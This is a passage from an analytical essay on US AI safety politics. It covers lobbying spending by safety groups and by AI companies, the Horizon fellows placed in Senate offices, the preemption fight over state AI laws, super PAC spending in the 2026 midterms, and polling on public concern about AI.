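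| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Registered to lobby from September 2023; its parent charity received a $5.2 million grant in 2022 | Rules on catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 1047 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $2.81 million on lobbying between April 2024 and early 2026 | "Responsible governance" of AI; provisions in annual spending bills |
| Encode | $90,000 of lobbying over three filings | Monitoring of AI innovation, ethics and safety |
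| ControlAI | About 1.2 full-time staff briefing Congress over nine months to May 2026 | A ban on developing superintelligence |

These figures are small by Washington's standards. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, the biggest spender in the table, spent not much more than that over about two years. But the comparison between companies and safety groups is imperfect, because Anthropic's lobbying also covered AI safety standards.

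Disclosed lobbying spending is an imprecise measure of advocacy for AI safety. It covers a group's lobbying on every issue. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, also lobbied on the Take It Down Act, which concerns intimate images. Disclosed spending also leaves out most research, publicity and election spending. Public First Action, which advocates AI safety and received $20 million from Anthropic in 2026, is tied to three super PACs, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

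The groups also ask for different things. Legis1 places Americans for Responsible Innovation between companies that want light rules and advocates who warn of extinction. In January 2026 the group hired two lobbyists with no congressional experience, which Legis1 interprets as a bet that technical knowledge matters more than connections. ControlAI asks members to recognise extinction risk and supports an outright ban. A member of Congress who wants to act on AI safety can therefore hear from one group that better monitoring would help and from another that only a ban will. This conflicting advice could dilute the message or make the moderate group's proposals look more reasonable.

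### Fellows in Senate offices

An organisation can also pay for someone to work inside a congressional office. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits cover the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. In October 2023 Bordelon reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was doing this for more than a dozen fellows working on AI in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. The money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows in 2022. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of the movement's adherents think advanced AI threatens human survival.

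Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's office had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Photographs from the closed AI Insight Forum that September show at least two of the fellows in the room.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the fellows might help write rules for both companies. Two AI researchers were more worried about the agenda. Deborah Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley, thought a focus on extinction would distract legislators from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, of Brown University, feared that AI safety advocates would use up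 Congress's limited attention, saying "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention".

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that it was "misguided" to think it or its grantees acted for financial gain. Both men pointed to other organisations that pay for technology fellows in Congress. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 partly contradicts the claim of neutrality. In it, the foundation said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued ideological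 diversity and expected no particular worldview.

Several offices played down the fellows' influence. A spokesperson for Heinrich said that the senator decided policy and that senior aides supervised the fellow. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy and mostly helped with the senator's work on a biotechnology commission.

Politico followed up that December with *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, which described effective altruists as dominating Washington's approach to AI. One researcher, who spoke anonymously for fear of losing funding, said that sheer repetition was persuading legislators to focus on existential risk. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that working on catastrophic risks did not mean dismissing other research, and that critics had called the foundation's work on pandemics speculative before COVID-19. Samuel Hammond, the think-tank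 economist, said that Washington could work on near-term and existential risks at once, and that effective altruists were sincere.

Neither investigation shows that the fellows changed what their senators paid attention to. An office that already led on AI would be especially keen to have a specialist, so the senators' interest may explain the fellows' presence rather than the reverse. This is more likely if Zwetsloot was right that Horizon didn't choose the offices. The plan that Schumer and his three colleagues published in May 2024 also left most questions about catastrophic risk to committees, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fellows had captured the offices that wrote it. The fellows could still have had smaller effects, such as getting alignment onto one forum's programme.

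The evidence only partly supports the suspicion that safety rules would protect the leading companies. Altman asked for licences, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them in June 2023, writing that licensing "looks like picking winners".

The foundation's grants to think tanks make it harder to separate experts from advocates. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and had given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million by 2021. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Researchers from both institutions testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 about long-term risks from AI. Both institutions say that funders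 have no control over their conclusions, and they may well be right. But without the grants, researchers with the same views might not have been working in Washington with time to prepare testimony.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also lobbies directly through an affiliated fund. The fund filed two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 paid to the same lobbying firm, according to Legis1. Neither report lists a subject, so the payments may have been unrelated to AI.

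### What happened after the briefings

The most direct evidence that briefings work comes from Britain. ControlAI began contacting British politicians in December 2024, with about three staff and no contacts in Parliament. It asked each politician to sign a statement that repeats expert warnings of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. By May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures. According to lgonza, about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting later signed. By contrast, more than 10,000 emails from ControlAI's British subscribers produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

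Two members of Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI, wrote the assessment and let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose both facts. A larger problem is that the 48.5 per cent figure has no comparison group. Politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction from AI are presumably more worried about it than those who ignore the invitation. Some may already have held the view and only needed something to sign. For them, the briefings would have made existing concern visible, much as Hall and Deardorff would predict. That is still an effect on attention, but a smaller one than persuading sceptics would be.

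Signing a statement is also a weak commitment. Before ControlAI's campaign, the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI was Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, according to lgonza. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute showed a film on Capitol Hill about how AI could cause a nuclear war. At the event, Emilia Javorsky, who worked for the institute, urged Lieu to restrict the open release of AI models. He was noncommittal, and several minutes later he told Politico that he wasn't sure AI posed the kind of threat that such groups described.

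Lieu also said that very few groups were asking him to regulate facial recognition because of its biases. Advocates had evidently influenced which dangers he heard about, even though they hadn't persuaded him to act on the danger they cared about most. This gives Raji's worry some support.

In Canada the campaign seems to have achieved more than signatures. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the organisation's work there led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, where witnesses included people from ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Hearings are better evidence of an effect on the agenda than signatures. But this is ControlAI's own account, and it doesn't show what the committee would have done without the campaign.

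ControlAI's American campaign is newer. In about nine months, the group briefed 18 members of Congress and aides from more than 90 offices. The Center for AI Policy held far more meetings, but Congress passed nothing like its model bill. Those meetings could still have affected hearings or letters.

Senator Mitt Romney's reaction to testimony in September 2023 shows how hard it is to tell who influenced whom. After Alstott and others testified, he said that they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The testimony clearly affected him, but his wording suggests that he was already frightened.

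Events can also draw the attention of members whom nobody has briefed. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) linked the safety proposals of September 2026 to concern about recent cyber incidents. The safety groups had been visiting offices for up to three years by then, so they may have helped members respond quickly, or they may have had little to do with the response.

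Safety groups could learn more about their own influence with little extra effort. At 90 offices in nine months, ControlAI would need about four and a half years to brief all 535. If it briefed them in random order, it could compare the letters, statements and sponsorships of the offices it had briefed with those of the offices still waiting. Prior concern about AI would be about equally common in both groups, so any difference would be the effect of the briefings.

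### Three researchers for every advocate

Donors have to decide how much to spend on advocacy without that evidence. In 2025 Green-Lowe, then the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, wrote that the center's traditional donors had declined to keep funding it and that it would close within 30 days unless it found more money. In the same series of essays he estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and argued that this ratio was backwards.

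Green-Lowe argued that a company that releases a dangerous model early keeps most of the profit but bears only a small part of the harm if something goes wrong. He thought researchers already understood this problem well, and that the remaining task was to change the incentives, which takes political effort. He also thought some measures were clearly worth having despite the uncertainties, above all a rule that developers must check with an outside party, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing billion-dollar models. He estimated that a strict version would cost the industry about $1 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue. In his view, more research would do little to improve the odds of passing such rules, and AI companies would not wait for it.

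The part about incentives is persuasive. The claim that researchers have settled enough about policy is less so, because Raji and other AI experts thought the licensing at the centre of his group's model bill would entrench the largest companies.

The ratio of researchers to advocates is less useful to donors than it seems, because they need to know what one more advocate would add compared with one more researcher. A field could have too few advocates at three to one or too many at one to one. If lobbying works by giving offices information they can use, one advocate may well need several researchers to produce it. The ratio also depends on how people like Alstott are counted. He worked as a researcher, but he drafted a proposal, circulated it to congressional staff and testified in the Senate. If there are many like him, the shortage of advocates is smaller than Green-Lowe thought.

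More advocacy can also do harm. Some AI safety advocates worked mainly with the Biden administration, whose 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report safety tests. Green-Lowe later called it careless to push for an order that only one party supported, and thought going around Congress had made it harder to pass laws afterwards. He advised groups to insist on cosponsors from both parties. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In Green-Lowe's experience, Republican staff weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risk but were waiting to learn the new administration's position. If so, the damage may not have been permanent.

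Green-Lowe had an interest in concluding that donors should fund advocacy, though that doesn't make the conclusion wrong. His organisation closed in mid-2025, the same week that another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, officially launched, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. By the following January the Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026) was filing lobbying reports, so donors were still funding advocacy, even if they had stopped funding his organisation.

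## Industry lobbying, election money and the power to block

Safety groups want Congress to pass legislation, but companies that dislike regulation mostly need it to do nothing. *Two Faces of Power* (1962), by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, argues that this kind of success is easy to overlook. Other political scientists had been measuring power by who won open disputes. Building on Schattschneider, Bachrach and Baratz thought that people also have power when they can confine public debate to issues that don't threaten them. They imagined a professor who plans to attack a policy at a faculty meeting but stays silent for fear of seeming disloyal or being the only one to object. No one has to defend the policy, and the minutes show no disagreement.

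A company can block an issue in Congress by keeping committees from examining it, or by preventing a vote after they do. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives an example of the first. The White House intervened to spare Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet from testifying at a Senate hearing scheduled for July 2026. The hearing concerned child safety, not AI safety. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, attributes the intervention to access that companies had bought, but it doesn't show that lobbying was the reason.

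Congress has held many hearings on AI since 2023 but passed very little AI legislation, so if the industry has blocked anything, it has mainly blocked votes rather than hearings. This pattern is clearer for AI in general than for AI safety, because a chair who considers a hearing on loss of control and drops the idea usually leaves no public record. Critics of Bachrach and Baratz raised a similar problem when they complained that nobody can study an event that didn't happen.

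### What money can buy

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech tested how far money decides what happens in Washington. They drew lobbyists at random from federal disclosure reports and asked each one about the issue they had worked on most recently, so that famous fights wouldn't dominate the sample. This gave them 98 issues from around 1999 to 2002. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped the participants in each issue by the outcome they wanted, and compared each side's resources with what happened.

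About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, but when policy did change, it tended to change a lot. Resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and failed campaigns.

Money predicted so little partly because rich groups often opposed other rich groups, and each had poorer allies. Wealthy groups had also already won many of the earlier contests that shaped existing policy, so money could have a large effect on that policy but little effect on whether it changes. A change has to get through every committee and past every leader, so opponents can block it at any of these points.

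Every issue in the study's sample had at least one lobbyist working on it, so the sample leaves out problems that never attracted one. The study therefore measures the power to prevent a vote much better than the power to prevent attention.

A failed bill is poor evidence of industry influence. Suppose that 90 per cent of AI safety bills fail when companies don't oppose them and 95 per cent fail when they do. Someone who put the chance that companies had opposed a particular bill at 50 per cent should raise it only to about 51 per cent on learning that the bill failed.

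There is almost no federal policy on AI safety, so anyone who prefers no rules has the advantage of the status quo without having won an earlier policy fight. That advantage is less secure than it would be in an older policy area, because no agency or long-standing programme depends on keeping things as they are. The first major law would become the new status quo, which gives every side a reason to fight hard over its details.

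### How much the industry spends

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, and Public Citizen have both counted AI lobbying from disclosure reports. OpenSecrets counts the organisations that lobbyists represent on AI. Its figures appear in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major Area of Focus* and ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Public Citizen counts individual lobbyists, including those who mention only data centres or self-driving vehicles. The approximate figures in the table come from the growth rates OpenSecrets reported.

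| Year | Organisations lobbying on AI (OpenSecrets) | Lobbyists working on AI (Public Citizen) | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 150 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | not given | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | about 160 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 460 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | about 660 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 774 | 3,570 | 26% |

AI lobbying was flat until 2022 and jumped in 2023, when the number of witnesses at AI hearings also jumped. Companies were probably responding to congressional attention at least as much as causing it. In 2025 corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of lobbyist-client pairings on AI issues. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

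The sums are less certain. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That figure leaves out companies' own lobbying staff, but it counts the full fee when a client paid for work on both AI and other subjects. Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026) reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 per cent on a year earlier. This implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government had called a record for the last quarter of that year. The two counts must use different methods, so the apparent rise from $37.2 million to more than $53 million isn't reliable.

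Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Amazon spent $17.89 million and Alphabet $13.1 million. Companies that specialise in advanced AI spend less but are catching up. Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

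Much of this spending serves purposes other than resisting safety rules. Oprysko found that some newcomers mainly wanted to sell AI tools to the government. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, largely to protect copyright from AI companies. Filings for the third quarter of 2026 show that Anthropic lobbied on child safety, chip exports and data centres' electricity costs, while OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests and frameworks for safety oversight. A company that lobbies on a safety framework may want to strengthen it, weaken it or make it suit its own products.

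Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, thinks the lobbying has worked. In a Financial Times story carried by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), she said the industry lost badly when it tried to get Congress to stop states from regulating, but little else had changed on regulation and the companies had had a good quarter. She attributed the government's reliance on soft signals instead of enforceable rules to the lobbying offensive. In 2024, some legislators and lobbyists also told the Associated Press that lobbying was working, pointing to the lack of movement on AI bills. They may be right, but stalled bills are weak evidence of it. The defeat Kak mentions is more informative because the companies were asking Congress for a change.

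### The fight over preemption

States introduced most of the more than 1,000 AI bills proposed in the first four months of 2025, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). Companies could rely on Congress to do nothing, but that didn't protect them from fifty state legislatures. To stop the states, they had to get a law through Congress, with all the disadvantages that advocates of regulation usually face.

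Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill. The timing seemed favourable. At a Senate hearing that May called "Winning the AI Race", Sam Altman said that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" and that he couldn't see how to comply with 50 sets of rules. He had asked senators for regulation two years earlier. The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it.

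In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, then withdrew from the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing the moratorium. Cruz voted for removal once he had lost, so the count exaggerates opposition to the idea, but it does show that hardly any senators wanted to be on record defending it.

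The industry tried again in November, when Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal rule (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Supporters hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked to the press. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht interpreted the draft order as a way to force Congress to act, since members who were comfortable with state regulation had no reason to hurry. He wrote that the opposition stretched from Steve Bannon to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

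Republican leaders left preemption of state AI laws out of the defence bill, and President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. According to Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill*, the order told agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws they considered onerous, tied some federal broadband money to states' policies, and prepared the Justice Department to sue. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the order also directed the president's advisers to draft a recommendation for Congress.

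Mitchell (2026) reports in *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* that the White House framework, released on 20 March 2026, asked Congress for "a minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "fifty discordant ones". The framework left most of the details to Congress and included age verification to protect children. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Mitchell that child protections were the only way to win over the groups that had opposed preemption. One of those groups, the conservative child-safety coalition Alliance for a Better Future, had already held 15 meetings on Capitol Hill within two weeks of its launch. Some of the coalition's allies objected that the framework made parents, rather than companies, responsible for children's safety. By the November elections Congress still hadn't passed a preemption law.

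The moratorium drew more congressional attention to AI than most of the warnings had. It led to a rare recorded vote on AI by the full Senate, and preemption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). It also gave child-safety groups, unions, state officials and safety groups something to oppose together. A vote to strip states of their powers is easy to explain in an advertisement. According to Leicht, an organiser of the new pro-regulation super PAC network was already comparing a vote for preemption to a vote for the Iraq War.

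Public interest in AI was growing regardless of the fight, which drew more attention to who should write the rules than to how dangerous AI might be. Leicht, who favours a compromise, argued that safety advocates lose influence within their own coalition as AI becomes more prominent, because the rules they want are narrow and other anti-AI measures are more popular. Delay could stop preemption, but it gave them no route to a federal safety law, which the same bias towards the status quo would make harder to pass.

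### The money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. The AI industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its donors included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It was modelled on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to spend more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, as a warning to other politicians not to oppose the industry.

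Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, the Republican who also lobbied on superintelligence, set up Public First in response (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Its non-profit arm raised $80 million, about half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). AI companies were therefore funding both sides of the argument about how strictly to regulate them.

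The final totals come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV Profit. The Public First figure comes from the group itself.

| Network | Spending | Congressional candidates backed | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races still uncalled |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

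Leading the Future's success rate looks much better, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. Usually, more than 90 per cent of House members who run again win, so a donor who chose 48 of them at random would expect about 43 winners. The two networks also spent most of their money early, putting $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised a few days before the vote in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

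The clearest contest over AI safety was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a New York law that makes AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future made him its first target and spent more than $8 million against him. Super PACs that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million for him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 39 per cent to 35.

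Supporters of both sides could cite that result in their favour. Lasher had the endorsement of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, so Bores might have lost even without the industry's opposition. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chances rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 per cent on the day before the vote, and some observers concluded that the attacks had raised his profile. But Lasher's chances also rose, from 61 to 68 per cent, so Bores gained mainly at the expense of the other candidates. In his victory speech Lasher said he wouldn't take his cues from either company.

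Two other state legislators who had written AI laws won House seats with help from Public First. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and its successor SB 53, and Manny Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's AI law. Both know the subject and have already tried to legislate on it, so they could affect the next Congress's attention to AI safety more than two members usually would.

Leading the Future's worst loss was in South Carolina, where it and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, in a state Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the winner, Annie Andrews, campaigned on protecting children online. Two Republican House candidates also lost after the network spent more than $500,000 supporting each of them. But 2026 was a very good year for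 Democrats everywhere, and voters were angry about prices and a war with Iran, so these results are weak evidence about AI safety. They suggest that AI money couldn't save candidates from a national swing.

Elections can also affect Congress through fear. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future had wanted to scare legislators away from taking risks on AI safety, as Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports. If it worked, some members who would have introduced a bill didn't, which is the kind of effect Bachrach and Baratz described. Researchers can't count these members directly, but they could compare how many AI safety bills members sponsored before and after the campaign against Bores, separating those with an upcoming competitive primary from those without one. If members fear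 the super PACs, sponsorship should drop more among those facing competitive primaries.

The public evidence suggests otherwise. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thought members would fear opposing voters on AI more than they would fear pro-AI spending. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. The network spent more than $2 million helping Byron Donalds on his way to becoming governor of Florida, but he ended up supporting state AI regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded in June that industry groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters. If so, the spending drew attention to a subject on which most of the public wanted more regulation.

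The money may still help prevent votes on bills. Candidates it helped will probably take the network's calls, and any group that can hold a minority of the Senate together can usually stop a bill. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the elections that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

### Did talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Some critics think companies gained from the warnings as well as from the lobbying. According to the AI Now Institute, extinction became the main focus of concern in 2023, which often drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, such as discrimination, and drew officials away from enforcing existing laws. This focus also brought government closer to the industry. Most of the resulting safety work was voluntary, and companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic helped the government's AI Safety Institute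 set its standards.

Officials who believe that only a few companies understand a catastrophic danger will naturally ask those companies for help, and are then less likely to investigate them. This argument is stronger than the charge that safety advocates were insincere, because it does not depend on their motives.

Defenders of work on catastrophic risk reply that government can deal with both kinds of harm, and there is some experimental support for their view. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants and showed some of them headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which most people considered more pressing. The experiments tested ordinary people, though,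 who don't have to choose between subjects for limited hearing time as Congress does.

Congress's record gives little support to the strongest version of the criticism, that concern about extinction crowded out present harms. If it had, we would expect laws or at least votes on extinction. The most prominent AI safeguard that Congress passed in those years was the Take It Down Act, which concerns a present harm. When the administration turned away from AI safety in 2025, Congress still didn't legislate against biased software, and the House voted to suspend state laws on it. The change of president confounds this comparison, but it suggests that rules on discrimination faced bigger obstacles than competition from concern about extinction.

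The industry's response to SB 1047 also complicates the idea that warnings of catastrophe served companies by drawing government attention away from present harms. The bill covered only catastrophic risks from the largest models, so it should have suited companies that wanted this shift. But large parts of the industry fought it, and eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to the governor against it. AI Now cites the industry's opposition as proof that its support for regulation was shallow. Both readings are consistent with companies welcoming talk of extinction while it led to voluntary promises, then opposing a bill that made those promises binding.

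The agreement companies reached at the White House on 29 September 2026 fits this pattern. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", according to Infobae. Voluntary promises can reduce the pressure for a law, because members of Congress who are reluctant to legislate can cite them as a reason to wait. They can also help supporters of a law, who can ask why companies object to being legally required to do what they have already promised.

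## Public concern, news coverage and elections

Companies can block a bill at little risk to their allies in Congress if voters who support the bill don't choose candidates based on the issue. In October 2026 two-thirds of American adults thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Eighty per cent of Democrats, 66 per cent of independents and 54 per cent of Republicans held this view. But its effect on a member of Congress depends on how many people would change their vote because of it.

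Suppose 200,000 of a district's 300,000 voters want stricter rules on AI. Whether their member of Congress has to respond depends on how many of them would change their vote over it and how close the last election was. If they all choose their candidate on prices or immigration, the member loses nothing by ignoring them. If 9,000 of them, 3 per cent of the district's voters, would switch to the opponent over AI, the gap between the two candidates changes by 18,000 votes. A member who won by 10,000 then has to take the issue seriously, while one who won by 60,000 doesn't.

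Members can also tell how much constituents care about an issue more easily than what they think of it, because people who care phone the office and raise it at meetings. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* (July 2026), Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, attributed her colleagues' new interest in AI to "more and more questions by their constituents". The article gives ambition as another motive. Jay Obernolte became policy chair of the House Republicans in 2026, and his predecessor, Kevin Hern, cited Obernolte's knowledge of AI when explaining his endorsement. Caleb Knapp, a lobbyist at the Alliance for Secure AI, said that many people expected AI to become a "kitchen-table issue". A member who believes this has a reason to work on AI before many voters care about it.

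### Which dangers worry people

The pollsters in October also asked 2,545 adults how great various risks from AI were.

| Possible result of AI's growth | Share who called the risk high |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

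Extinction ranks last on this list of concerns, but hacking, which ranks first, is also an AI safety problem if it can cause serious harm. Advocates who talk to members about cyberattacks therefore have more public support than those who talk about extinction. The partisan gap on extinction is also fairly wide, with 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans calling the risk high.

People can call every risk high, so these figures don't show which one they would vote on. Pollsters get closer to that by asking for the single most important issue, and AI ranks low on such questions. Only 3 per cent of voters chose AI data centres in an October NBC News poll, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that an AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs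 well ahead of AI. Still, 3 per cent is a large change for data centres, which Reason thinks nobody would have named in 2024.

### Do members of Congress follow the public?

Polls can't show whether members of Congress react to what voters think. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested this with posts on Twitter, now X, from January 2017 to December 2019. He collected about 4.9 million public posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He then used keyword lists to find three frames: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries. A post could contain more than one frame, or none.

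His first method compared two series at a time to test whether members posted more about AI in weeks when the public did, after allowing for the trend in each series and its tendency to carry over from one week to the next. He expressed the results in standard deviations, which measure how far a typical week is from the average. When public posting was one standard deviation higher, members published 1.49 more posts that week, an increase of 22 per cent on their usual 6.66.

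| Subject of members' posts | Usual number a week | Extra posts when the public posted more | Extra posts when the *Times* published more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 (22%) | 0.87 (13%) |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 (20%) | 0.41 (18%) |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 (13%), not significant | 0.27 (14%), not significant |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 (4%), not significant | 0.03 (4%), not significant |

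The increase is small in absolute terms, since an extra 1.49 posts a week is about six a month from a Congress of 535 members. The percentage also depends on the base. The 1,477 posts average about 9.5 a week over three years, so the figure of 6.66 presumably comes from a narrower calculation. With 9.5 as the base, the increase would be about 16 per cent.

Same-week comparisons can't show who moved first. Schiff therefore also used vector autoregression, which researchers have applied to congressional attention to climate change as well. This method predicts each series from the recent past of all the series, including its own. If last week's public posts help to predict this week's congressional posts, even after accounting for what Congress and the *Times* did last week, then the public moved first. Here is one such equation, simplified and with invented numbers:

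Congress's posts this week = 1 + (0.4 × Congress's posts last week) + (0.1 × thousands of public posts last week)

If the public posts 32,000 times every week, Congress settles at 7 posts a week, since 1 + 2.8 + 3.2 = 7. If the public posts 10,000 extra times in a single week, Congress publishes one extra post the following week. Because Congress's posting also depends on how much it posted the week before, it publishes another 0.4 of a post the week after and 0.16 the week after that, for a total of about 1.7 extra posts once later weeks are included.

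Schiff estimated three such equations together, for the public, Congress and the *Times*, using data from the previous two weeks. Increases in public posting preceded increases in congressional posting, but Congress had no clear effect on the public. The effect of the *Times* on Congress was smaller and uncertain. Public posting accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in members' posts about AI, and the rest had other causes, including members' own earlier posting.

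The ethics result matters most for AI safety because Schiff's ethics frame included safety, along with bias, inequality and human rights. If the public had no influence on members' posts about ethics, an association as large as the one he found would appear by chance about 15 per cent of the time. That is too weak to establish an effect, but with about two such posts a week from all of Congress, he could easily have missed a modest one.

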